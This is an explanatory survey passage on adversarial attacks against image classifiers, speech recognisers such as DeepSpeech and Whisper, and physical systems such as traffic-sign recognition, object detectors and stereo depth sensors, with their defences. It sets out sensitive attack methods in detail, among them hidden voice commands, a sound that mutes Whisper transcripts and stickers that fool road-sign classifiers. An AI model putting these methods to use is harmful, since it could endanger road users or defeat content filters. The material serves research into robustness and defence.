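Suppose the network correctly labels an image "cat". The attacker adds noise until the label changes, then runs a binary search between the original and the noisy image to find one that is only just misclassified. The attacker then submits about 100 copies of that image, each nudged in a different random direction. A nudge counts as +1 if the label stays wrong and −1 if it returns to "cat". Averaging the directions with these signs estimates the gradient's direction. The attacker moves the image that way, further into the wrong class, then runs another binary search back towards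 the original. The resulting image is usually closer to the original than the last one. Later rounds use more nudges to improve the estimate.

On a CIFAR-10 network, HopSkipJump's median L2 perturbation fell from 0.56 after 1,000 queries to 0.21 after 5,000, compared with a RobustBench budget of 0.5. Boundary Attack, an older label-only method, had a median of 2.78 after 1,000 queries. ImageNet was harder, with HopSkipJump's median at 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. Chen and colleagues report that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes. However, a service could notice and block a long run of nearly identical images. An attacker can avoid querying the target by making the perturbation on a different network, as *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial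 Attacks* (2026) does, and relying on it to fool the target too.

### Sparse attacks on larger images

Later sparse attacks, which change only a few values, use the same search methods. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) applied random search under an L0 budget, which limits how many values can change. Its untargeted attack outperformed the other black-box attacks tested, and even the white-box ones, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

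Large images are still harder to attack. *GreedyPixel* (2025), a black-box attack that works through an image pixel by pixel, was more effective on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, whose images are larger, because a limited number of queries covers only some of a large image's pixels. It also succeeded often against a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and compares them.

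Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, attacked ImageNet networks using only the final label. Their attack starts with an image that the network already misclassifies and restores groups of values to the original, keeping each restoration only if the label stays wrong. Restoring large groups works well at first, but near the end it tends to bring back the correct label. A program learns from earlier successes and failures how large the groups should be and in which order to test them. With at most 0.5 per cent of the values changed, the attack succeeded on 75.5 per cent of images for ResNet-50 and 73.0 per cent for a vision transformer, compared with 29.0 and 15.5 per cent for an earlier method.

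In a 224 by 224 image, 0.5 per cent is about 750 values, or 250 whole pixels. The newer network was about as easy to fool as the older one, but the attack changed hundreds of pixels. Morshed and colleagues still list transformers' vulnerability to one-pixel attacks as a subject for future research.

### Why test with both L0 and L∞

A network that resists one kind of perturbation may fail against another. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) warned that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and the reverse. Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, turned this into a proposal to test every network with both L0 and L∞ attacks. (Their research group also devised Raw Zero-Shot, which probes a network with a class it never saw in training.)

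They chose these two norms because each controls how a change is spread over the image, which an L2 budget does not. They show an image altered beyond recognition by a change with an L2 norm of 356, on the 0–255 scale. Turning a single pixel from black to white has a larger L2 norm, about 442, yet leaves the picture perfectly recognisable. (Kotyan and Vargas give 765 for that pixel, but this is the sum of its three changes.)

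They attacked seven networks and three defences on 100 CIFAR-10 images, using only soft labels. Their search method, CMA-ES, is related to differential evolution. It draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts that distribution towards the best ones. The table gives the attack's success rate, which they call "adversarial accuracy", so lower figures mean a more robust network. The three defences in the last rows protect a ResNet.

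| Network or defence | Clean accuracy | 3 pixels | 10 pixels | 3 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 95.12% | 55% | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| DenseNet | 94.54% | 43% | 78% | 68% | 74% |
| ResNet | 92.67% | 52% | 85% | 71% | 83% |
| Network in Network | 90.87% | 62% | 90% | 86% | 92% |
| All-convolutional network | 88.46% | 31% | 77% | 70% | 75% |
| CapsNet | 79.03% | 37% | 57% | 34% | 97% |
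| LeNet | 73.57% | 86% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 87.11% | 52% | 86% | 12% | 57% |
| Total variance minimisation | 47.55% | 12% | 24% | 4% | 14% |
| Feature squeezing | 92.37% | 49% | 78% | 63% | 74% |

Kotyan and Vargas also ranked the seven networks against L0 and L∞ attacks over a wide range of budgets. CapsNet, whose design differs sharply from the others', came first against L0 attacks but fourth against L∞ attacks. The other six kept the same order in both rankings: the all-convolutional network, DenseNet, ResNet, Network in Network, WideResNet and LeNet.

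The result for adversarial training is a stronger reason to use both norms, because an L∞ test alone would not have shown where the training failed to help. Compared with the undefended ResNet, adversarial training cut the success rate of the 3-level attack from 71 to 12 per cent, but the 3-pixel attack succeeded on 52 per cent of images in both cases. The training used PGD with an L∞ budget, so the network learned to resist small changes across the image but gained no measurable resistance to large changes to a few pixels.

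Attacks with similar overall success rates can also succeed on different images. The 10-pixel and 10-level attacks on ResNet had success rates only 2 percentage points apart, yet about 17 per cent of the images were vulnerable to one but not the other. With only 100 images, gaps of a few points in the table could be due to chance, but the effect of adversarial training is much larger. The results support adding an L0 test to the usual L∞ one, but they don't show that the two are sufficient. Kotyan and Vargas acknowledge that neither covers rotating or shifting an image.

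Networks can also be trained specifically to resist L0 attacks. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports results on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Its most robust network classified 63.8 per cent of unaltered images correctly, and 55.3 per cent under the strongest test with an L0 budget of 10.

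## Altered recordings that change what a speech recogniser hears

An attacker can add quiet noise to a recording so that people still hear the original words but a speech recogniser transcribes different ones. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used a white-box attack to make Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech transcribe recordings as whole sentences that nobody had spoken.

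### From a waveform to letters

A digital recording is a list of numbers that traces a sound wave. The recordings in this attack have 16,000 numbers per second, each a whole number between about −32,768 and 32,768. DeepSpeech divides the list into 50 frames per second and calculates how much energy each frame has at different frequencies. A recurrent network processes the frames in order, carrying information forward from earlier frames. For each frame it outputs soft labels for 28 symbols: the 26 letters, a space and a "blank", which means no new letter.

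DeepSpeech turns a sequence of symbols into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks. For example, "a a b – – b", where each dash is a blank, becomes "abb". The blanks between the two b's stop them from merging.

Many sequences produce the same text, because people speak at different speeds and a letter can last for several frames. The transcripts in the training data don't show when each letter begins, so the loss has to allow for every possible timing. Suppose a recording has three frames, and the network gives these soft labels:

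| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Five sequences, called alignments, give the word "no". The probability of each is the product of its three soft labels: 0.126 for "n n o", 0.168 for "n o o", 0.126 for "n – o", 0.036 for "– n o" and 0.084 for "n o –". These add up to 0.54, and the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is minus the natural logarithm of this total, or 0.62. An attack that fixed one alignment in advance might miss another that needs a quieter change to the sound. A ten-second recording has 500 frames and far too many alignments to list, but a standard algorithm computes the total without listing them.

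### Minimising the loss and the loudness together

Carlini and Wagner measure the perturbation δ in decibels relative to the recording x:

dB_x(δ) = 20 · log₁₀(largest value in δ ÷ largest value in x), ignoring signs.

Decibels here measure the largest change to the recording (the L∞ norm of the perturbation δ) relative to its loudest point, on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB the largest change is a tenth of the loudest value, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth.

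For a target sentence t, the attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), with dB_x(δ) no higher than a limit τ.

As in Szegedy and colleagues' attack on images, c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and keeping the loss for the target low. The attack starts with a high limit, τ, and lowers it each time it finds a perturbation that works, until it can find no quieter one.

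Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings of speech, chose ten wrong sentences for each, and altered the recordings to make DeepSpeech transcribe them as those sentences. Every attempt succeeded, with success defined as a transcription that matched the chosen sentence letter for letter. The mean distortion was −31 dB, which they compare to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room.

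| Task | Mean distortion | Largest change, as a share of the loudest value |
|---|---|---|
| Speech into a chosen sentence | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| The same, with a refined loss | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Classical music into a chosen sentence | −20 dB | 10% |
| Speech into 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Speech into silence | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", the CTC loss still falls as the attack makes the A more certain, even though the A is already correct. The refined loss avoids this by keeping the alignment that the first attack found and ignoring any letter that is already the most probable in its frame. It works reliably only if the recogniser picks the most probable symbol in each frame. A recogniser that compares many alignments often outputs something close to the target but not identical.

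A single FGSM step could cause untargeted errors, such as misspellings, but was not effective at producing a chosen sentence. The loss fell at first and then levelled off. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the linear explanation for the panda image doesn't apply to audio. But the comparison is a little unfair, because any wrong label was enough for the panda attack, while a chosen sentence requires many letters to change in the right order.

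### Hiding a change beneath louder sounds

A limit on the largest change applies equally at every moment and frequency, but people hear some changes more easily than others. A loud tone can hide, or mask, a quieter one at a nearby frequency. MP3 compression uses this effect to discard sounds that listeners would not notice. An attacker can use it to add sounds that the recording will mask.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues took their hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. For each short window of a recording, they calculated how much energy they could add at each frequency before a listener would notice. During the attack, they shrank the gradient wherever the perturbation was close to this limit. They attacked Kaldi, a recogniser in which a neural network estimates the probability of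 each speech sound and a separate search finds the likeliest words.

They measured success by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. It can exceed 100 per cent, because a recogniser can add any number of words. In the table, the "correct" text is the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means a successful attack.

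| Version of the attack, after 500 steps | Word error rate | Average excess over the hearing thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing thresholds | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| Hearing thresholds | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| Hearing thresholds and a better alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

The better alignment places each sound of the target sentence where it best fits the original recording. This made the attack quieter and more accurate. With up to 5,000 steps, 91% to 98% of attempts across various settings produced the exact target sentence.

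In a listening test, 22 people transcribed the original recordings with a word error rate of 12.59 per cent and the altered ones with 12.61 per cent. None of them could make out the hidden sentence. But in a second test, where listeners could compare the versions directly, they usually rated the original higher, so they could still hear many of the changes.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closer to an inaudible attack. They first found a small perturbation that fooled Lingvo, a recogniser made of a single neural network. Then they removed the L∞ limit and added a penalty for any energy above the masking threshold. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 dB, a perturbation of 46 dB there adds 6 to the penalty, while one of 35 dB adds nothing. The final perturbation can be large by the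 usual L∞ norm and still be hard to hear.

In all 1,000 attacks, Lingvo output the attackers' sentence without an error, although it transcribed only 58.6 per cent of the unaltered recordings perfectly. Listeners thought they heard noise in 23 per cent of the altered recordings, compared with 19 per cent of the originals and 66 per cent of recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's method. When they heard the altered and original versions together, they picked the original as more natural 66 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

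### Playing the sound in a room

All these attacks fed the altered file straight into the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner's recordings stopped working when they played them through a loudspeaker and recorded them with a microphone. The equipment cuts off some frequencies, the room adds background noise, and the walls return echoes. Each value that the microphone records is a weighted sum of the current sound and earlier sounds:

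recorded(n) = h₀ · x(n) + h₁ · x(n − 1) + h₂ · x(n − 2) + …

The weights h, called the room impulse response, depend on the size of the room, its surfaces and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone. For example, in a recording with 16,000 values per second, an echo that arrives 10 milliseconds late at half the volume adds 0.5 · x(n − 160) to each value. Such echoes mix the perturbation with delayed copies of itself and of the original recording.

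An attacker can make the perturbation survive this by minimising the average loss over many simulated rooms, a method researchers also use for physical objects. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, did so with 615 impulse responses. They also added random noise to the simulation and kept the perturbation between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. They hid three short phrases, such as "open the door", in each of two four-second music clips and played the results half a metre from a microphone. For each of the six combinations, they found an altered clip that DeepSpeech transcribed as the phrase ten times out of ten, both from a loudspeaker and over FM radio.

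These clips were the best of many. Testing one combination meant playing 500 candidates ten times each, which took more than 18 hours. The perturbations were also much louder than before. Yakura and Sakuma report the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average power of the music relative to that of the perturbation. It ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation is nearly as powerful as the music. Between 32 and 56 per cent of listeners noticed something abnormal, though nobody recognised the phrase without a list of choices.

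Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, tested Kaldi in a laboratory where they could change how long echoes lasted. They made 20 altered speech recordings for each setting of the attack, without using measurements of the laboratory. The reverberation time in the table is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB.

| Reverberation time | Word error rate, short echoes simulated | Exact successes | Word error rate, long echoes simulated | Exact successes |
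|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2% | 5 of 20 | 33.3% | 2 of 20 |
| 0.51 s | 68.9% | 1 of 20 | 42.0% | 2 of 20 |
| 0.65 s | 91.6% | 0 of 20 | 68.7% | 2 of 20 |

Simulating longer echoes helped in rooms with more reverberation but made the perturbation louder. When Schönherr and colleagues added hearing thresholds, at most 2 of 20 recordings worked, even at the shortest reverberation time. One recording succeeded from outside an office with the door open. They correctly argue that an attacker needs only one working recording and can test many beforehand, but most of their recordings failed.

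The attack also became easier to hear. Qin and colleagues tried to make an inaudible attack that could withstand echoes, and tested it only in simulated rooms. It succeeded about half the time, but listeners heard noise in 83 per cent of the recordings, compared with 6 per cent of the originals. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites an over-the-air attack that worked from 6 metres away, so distance alone does not reliably protect a speech recogniser.

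### Whisper resists noise better than attacks

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022 and trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, copes well with background noise and unfamiliar recordings. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether Whisper also withstands adversarial examples. They compared white noise as strong as the speech with PGD perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, which have a hundredth of the speech's L2 norm. The first row of the table shows an ordinary recogniser trained on far less data.

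| Model | Word error rate, unaltered | With white noise (0 dB) | With PGD (40 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Whisper base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Whisper small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% |

In all five of these multilingual Whisper models, the perturbation did more damage than noise 100 times its size. In two of the four English-only versions, the noise did slightly more damage. Whisper small, the closest in size to the SpeechBrain model, made far fewer errors than that model under white noise but about as many under PGD. The extra training data therefore helped it resist noise but gave it little protection from attack. Larger Whisper models resisted both better, but the largest still got about a third of the words wrong. A targeted attack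 made it write "OK Google, browse to evil.com" for 14 of 17 recordings, although this took a louder perturbation.

Olivier and Raj had to calculate most perturbations separately for each recording, which doesn't work against live speech. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead made one sound that an attacker can add to the start of any recording. Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time and stops when it produces an end marker. The attack searches for a 0.64-second sound that makes this marker the most likely first piece. It adjusts the sound's 10,240 values to raise the marker's probability across a training set of recordings, and limits the size of those values so that the sound is quieter than typical speech.

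The sound, which resembles static, made Whisper return an empty transcript for 97.8 to 99.7 per cent of new recordings, depending on the model. A random sound of the same length never did. The static-like sound also worked on more than 90 per cent of recordings from other collections, including talks and television broadcasts. Most failures were on long recordings, and the sound still made those transcripts much shorter. Someone could use it to get hate speech past an automatic filter, or to keep a private conversation from being transcribed.

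Raina and colleagues made a separate sound for each model and found that a sound made for one was unlikely to work on another. They tested Whisper's tiny to medium versions but not the large one. When they asked Whisper medium to translate speech into English instead of transcribing it, the sound silenced only 10.5 to 50.7 per cent of recordings, depending on the language. In *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, Shen (2025) studied attacks that suppress only part of the transcript to make them harder to notice.

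### Different recognisers, different errors

A recogniser's design affects what it writes under attack. *TransferBreaker* (2026) compared Whisper with recognisers that use CTC. A CTC recogniser produces one symbol per frame, which limits the length of its output, so its errors are mostly wrong or missing letters near the altered sound. Whisper bases each new word partly on the words it has already written, so a bad start can make it repeat itself or write fluent text unrelated to the recording. A reader could not tell from the fluent text alone that anything had gone wrong. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a late train became a subtitle credit that thanked viewers for watching.

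*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives a similar example with a ten-word sentence about someone roaming around a park. Random noise made Whisper's large version transcribe "roaming" as "blooming". An adversarial perturbation made it write about the Olympics and repeat "have fun watching people?" three times, which gave a word error rate of 250 per cent.

These differences also affect whether an attack on one recogniser works on another. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), perturbations made for CTC recognisers fooled other CTC recognisers but not Whisper small. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports successful transfer from Whisper small to CTC recognisers. Its attack alters a set of speech features and uses another network to generate new audio from them, rather than adding noise to the recording. People transcribed the new audio with a word error rate of only 5.47 per cent.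 A recogniser's resistance to noise made for another recogniser is therefore weak evidence that it is safe from black-box attacks.

Audio-language models answer questions about a recording as well as transcribing it. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacked models that combine sound, video and text by changing only the sound. The best attacks targeted the part of the model that converts sound into internal features. They succeeded up to 96 per cent of the time, but rarely worked on models with a different design. *AnchorPrompt* (2026) includes a test in which a synthetic voice speaks a wrong answer inside the recording. A model can fail this test even if it recognises every word correctly, because it must also determine which voice is reliable. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) separates resistance to deliberate attacks from resistance to natural changes such as echoes and accents, and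 Whisper's results show why one cannot be inferred from the other.

### What hardening has achieved

Simple filters offer limited protection. Schönherr and colleagues compressed their altered recordings as MP3 files, which disrupted the hidden sentence but did not restore the original one. Attackers can also prepare for compression. Carlini and Wagner made perturbations that survived MP3 compression, but with about 15 dB more distortion. Shen suggests defending Whisper with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. But Yakura and Sakuma's perturbations lay below 4,000 Hz, so a filter that removed them would also remove part of the range that carries speech.

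Olivier and Raj tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input. They tested it on Whisper base because Whisper already works well on noisy input.

| Added noise (standard deviation) | Word error rate, unaltered | With PGD (40 dB) | With PGD (35 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The smaller amount of noise removed most of the errors the attack caused, but nearly tripled the errors on ordinary speech. More noise made every figure worse. Smoothing's theoretical guarantee covers only perturbations within an L2 limit, so it does not extend to attacks that follow hearing thresholds.

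Raina and colleagues suggest transcribing each recording with several different models, since their silencing sound is specific to one model. This multiplies the computation, and they also trained a sound that worked on more than one Whisper model. Olivier and Raj recommend adversarial training for speech recognisers. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested its regenerated speech on adversarially trained Whisper models and on models that filter their input, and reports that the attack still transferred. A defence built around a limit on δ does not guarantee protection against an attack that replaces the whole waveform, just as L∞ training did not protect a CIFAR-10 network from changes to three pixels.

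## Stickers on road signs: attacks on physical objects

Playing an altered recording through a loudspeaker in a room can ruin the attack, and filming an altered object poses similar problems. The camera sees a road sign from changing distances and angles, in sun and in shade. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list further obstacles: printers cannot reproduce every colour, cameras miss very small changes, and an attacker can alter the sign but not the scenery behind it. The panda perturbation, which changes pixels by about one colour level out of 255, would probably not survive printing.

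Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still worked after they had printed them and photographed the prints with a phone. But the phone faced each page almost squarely, and printed markers let software straighten and crop the photograph. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and colleagues claimed in 2017 that such attacks rarely survive realistic changes of view, but two other groups soon made adversarial objects that still worked under those changes.

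### Averaging over many views

One of those groups, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of fooling the network on one image, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works on average over many random views. Let v be one such view, which might rotate the altered image, move it, darken it and add camera noise. For a target class t, the attack minimises

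the average, over views v, of [ L(θ, v(x + δ), t) + λ · D(v(x + δ), v(x)) ].

The first term is the loss for the target class, as in earlier targeted attacks, but computed on the image the network would receive from that view. D measures how different the altered and original objects would look to a person from the same view, and λ weights this difference.

To see why the averaging helps, suppose the attacker can raise two values on an object, one in a fine speck and one in a broad patch of colour. The table shows how much the target class's score changes when each value is raised by one unit.

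| | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine speck | +3 | −4 | +1 | 0 |
| Broad patch | +1 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1 |

An attacker who considers only view 1 raises both values and gains 4 there, but loses 3.2 in view 2. An attacker who uses the averages ignores the speck and gains about 1 in every view. In practice nobody can average over every possible view, so the attacker draws a new random sample of views at each step and follows the average gradient over that sample.

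For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues changed the texture, the colour pattern that covers the surface. When the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in a simple computer rendering is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so the gradient can pass from the picture back to the texture. At each step, they averaged over 40 views, with the object turned in any direction. For objects they meant to print, they also varied the brightness by a factor of 0.5 to 2 and each colour by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3, because colour 3D printers are inaccurate.

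They printed a turtle and a baseball, and randomly chose "rifle" as the turtle's target class and "espresso" as the baseball's. They walked around each object and took 100 photographs of it. The table compares the results with those from their simulated tests.

| Test | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated views | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 textures on 10 solid objects, simulated views | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
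| Printed turtle, photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network, an ImageNet classifier called Inception-v3, correctly classified the unaltered prints every time. When it didn't label the altered turtle "rifle", it often gave a related label, such as "revolver" or "holster". The test covered only two printed objects and one isolated classifier whose weights the attackers had. EOT offers no guarantee outside the range of views the attacker samples, and a wider range generally needs a larger, more visible perturbation.

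### How the stop-sign stickers worked

Eykholt and colleagues attacked real, full-sized stop signs. They averaged the loss over photographs of a sign taken at different distances, angles and light levels, and over artificial changes such as random crops and brightness shifts. They used photographs because simulated views alone might miss some physical effects.

They computed the stickers in two stages:

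1. They let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalised the sum of its changes, which favours a few strong changes over many weak ones. The places where it concentrated showed where the classifier was most sensitive.
2. They drew a mask over those places, in the shape of graffiti or of plain black and white blocks, and computed the perturbation again inside the mask only.

Eykholt and colleagues included a penalty in the calculation for colours that a printer can't reproduce. For each colour in the perturbation, they multiplied its distances from all the printable colours. The product is zero if the colour is printable, and grows as the colour gets further from the printable ones. They then printed the perturbation, cut it out and stuck it to the sign. The stickers are easy to see, but the researchers argued that people would take them for ordinary vandalism.

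They trained two classifiers as targets for the attack. LISA-CNN distinguished 17 common American signs with 91 per cent accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN distinguished German signs with 95.7 per cent accuracy. They had no German stop signs to experiment on, so they put American ones in GTSRB-CNN's data. In the stationary test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. In the drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car and filmed while driving at up to 20 miles an hour, from about 250 feet away until the car passed the sign. They classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that received the attackers' chosen label.

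| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Chosen label | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white blocks | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white blocks | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary percentages come from only 15 positions, so 80 per cent means 12 of them. All the positions more than 20 feet from the sign were directly in front of it. The method also worked on other objects. One sticker made Inception-v3 classify a microwave oven as a phone from nine of ten positions.

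For the drive-by test, Eykholt and colleagues recorded the sign with a phone in a car that was not self-driving, then cropped the sign out of each frame by hand to match the images used to compute the stickers. When they cropped semi-randomly instead, the black and white blocks produced the chosen label in 70 per cent of cases on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90 and 100 per cent of cases, respectively, so careful cropping mattered more for producing the chosen label than for causing an error.

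### Patches that work in any scene

The stop-sign stickers were made for one kind of object, but Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a printed patch that an attacker can place beside any object. They let the patch replace part of the image completely and use any colours, rather than keeping the change small.

They used a form of EOT that averaged over different photographs as well as over the patch's position, size and rotation. The patch therefore had to raise the target class's score wherever it appeared, without depending on a particular background. They trained one version against five ImageNet classifiers at once. When they put it on a table next to a banana, the label from VGG16, one of the five, changed from "banana" with 97 per cent confidence to "toaster" with 99 per cent.

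Brown and colleagues suggested that this works because ImageNet images have only one correct label each, even when they show several things. A classifier must learn to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. In support of this, a photograph of an actual toaster, pasted in at the same size, was much less effective than the patch. If they are right, a patch should have less effect on an object detector, which labels each object separately. They expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch was and label the other objects as usual.

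On a phone app whose classifier Brown and colleagues had not trained against, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture, perhaps partly because they had not adjusted its colours for printing. These tests, too, involved isolated classifiers and an image-recognition app, but they exposed a gap in defences built around small perturbations. An attacker who doesn't need to hide can make a larger change, especially if no person checks the camera's images.

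### From classifiers to detectors

A car's camera captures a whole scene rather than a cropped sign, so an object detector has to find each object in the frame, draw a box around it and label it. According to *Adversarial camera stickers*, Lu and colleagues found that the stop-sign stickers did not fool the leading detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues accepted that their paper dealt only with classifiers, but reported that an improved version of the attack succeeded against the YOLO detector.

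A flat patch can stop working when the camera moves to one side or something partly covers the patch. Later attacks therefore cover a whole vehicle with an adversarial texture. In *Targeted Adversarial Camouflage Texture for Fooling Object Detectors via Native Supervision Redirection*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to make detectors give a car a specific wrong label, such as "person". They replaced the correct label, "car", with "person" in the loss that normally trains a detector. They then kept the detector's weights fixed and adjusted the texture of a computer model of the car to reduce this loss. The training pictures came from CARLA, a driving simulator.

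They computed the textures using an old detector, YOLOv3, and tested them on others. In simulation, the "person" texture succeeded 51.91 per cent of the time on average across seven detectors. They also covered scale-model cars with printed textures and photographed them from five angles. In the best result they highlight, another detector, Mask R-CNN, labelled the car a person 88.60 per cent of the time at 90 degrees.

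A texture meant to make the detector report a bird worked less well. It cut a standard detection score for YOLOv8, a newer member of the YOLO family, by 59.87 per cent, so the detector often failed to recognise the car, but it frequently didn't report a bird either. Di and colleagues attribute this to printing and photographing, which blur fine detail. A detector seems to recognise people by broad shapes that survive the blurring, and birds by finer features that are lost. Blurring the textures in simulation supported this explanation. All of these tests used isolated detectors, and none used a full-sized car.

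### Testing the cars people buy

A production car recognizes traffic signs using a camera, a detector and software that decides which signs to act on. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on such a commercial system. The attackers altered speed-limit signs without access to the system's neural network, and they report that the signs consistently fooled the system in real driving.

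In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang and colleagues tested published academic attacks on commercial systems to see whether such success was typical. Some attacks are meant to hide a real sign from the car, while others are meant to make it detect a sign that isn't there.

Some attacks were highly reliable against certain functions of certain systems, but this success did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than expected. Academic attacks can therefore work on commercial cars, but a high success rate on a research model is weak evidence that they will.

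Wang and colleagues suggest that one major reason is that many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed its location. A sticker that hides the sign must then work in every frame, because a single correct detection is enough to store the sign.

Suppose the car processes 30 frames as it approaches a stop sign, and a sticker hides the sign in 95 per cent of them. If the car went by the majority of frames, as Eykholt and colleagues assumed, the attack would almost certainly succeed. If the car instead keeps a sign in memory after one detection, and the frames are independent, the chance that it never detects the sign is 0.95 to the power 30, or about 21 per cent. Memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because a fake that the car detects in only 5 per cent of frames has about a 79 per cent chance of entering the memory. Both effects would be weaker in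 practice, because consecutive frames look alike and so are not independent.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed new measures of success based on whether the whole system ends up with the wrong sign, rather than on how many frames the detector gets wrong. By these measures, attacks that hide a sign are harder than earlier papers implied, and attacks that add one can be easier.

Attackers may face obstacles besides memory. If they don't know a car's network, they have to rely on perturbations made for a different model, which often fail. Frame-by-frame success rates, including the 84.8 per cent from the stop-sign test, therefore do not directly measure the risk to a car on the road.

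### Making an obstacle look nearer or farther

A memory for signs is no help if the car misjudges how far away something is. Many vehicles and robots estimate distance with stereo cameras, two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one hardly shifts. The distance is

focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift,

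with the focal length and the shift both measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, an object 7 metres away shifts by about 43 pixels.

The software finds the shift by matching each part of the left-hand image to the most similar part of the right-hand one. A repeating pattern has several good matches. If stripes on the object repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 33 and 53 pixels match almost as well as 43. A shift of 33 pixels would put the object 9.1 metres away, and a shift of 53 would put it 5.7 metres away.

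The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) describes a study by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities that found this weakness in several sensors, traditional algorithms and neural networks. In one driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the autonomous vehicle behind it judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site, which provides stronger evidence than a test on an isolated model. However, they did not test production cars on public roads, and the university's announcement gives no success rates.

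Rampazzi points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects could cause the same error without an attacker, so the team's defences target the ambiguous match itself. The team changed the traditional algorithms to recognise repeating patterns and avoid choosing the wrong distance, and modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns.

In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch that simply repeated a pattern hardly affected the distance estimate, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. Spacing the repeats in a regular grid, with gaps between them, made the attack much stronger. The improved patch also worked in real conditions against an Intel RealSense, a commercial depth camera. The University of Florida team also reports that a small pattern can be enough if an attacker places it well.

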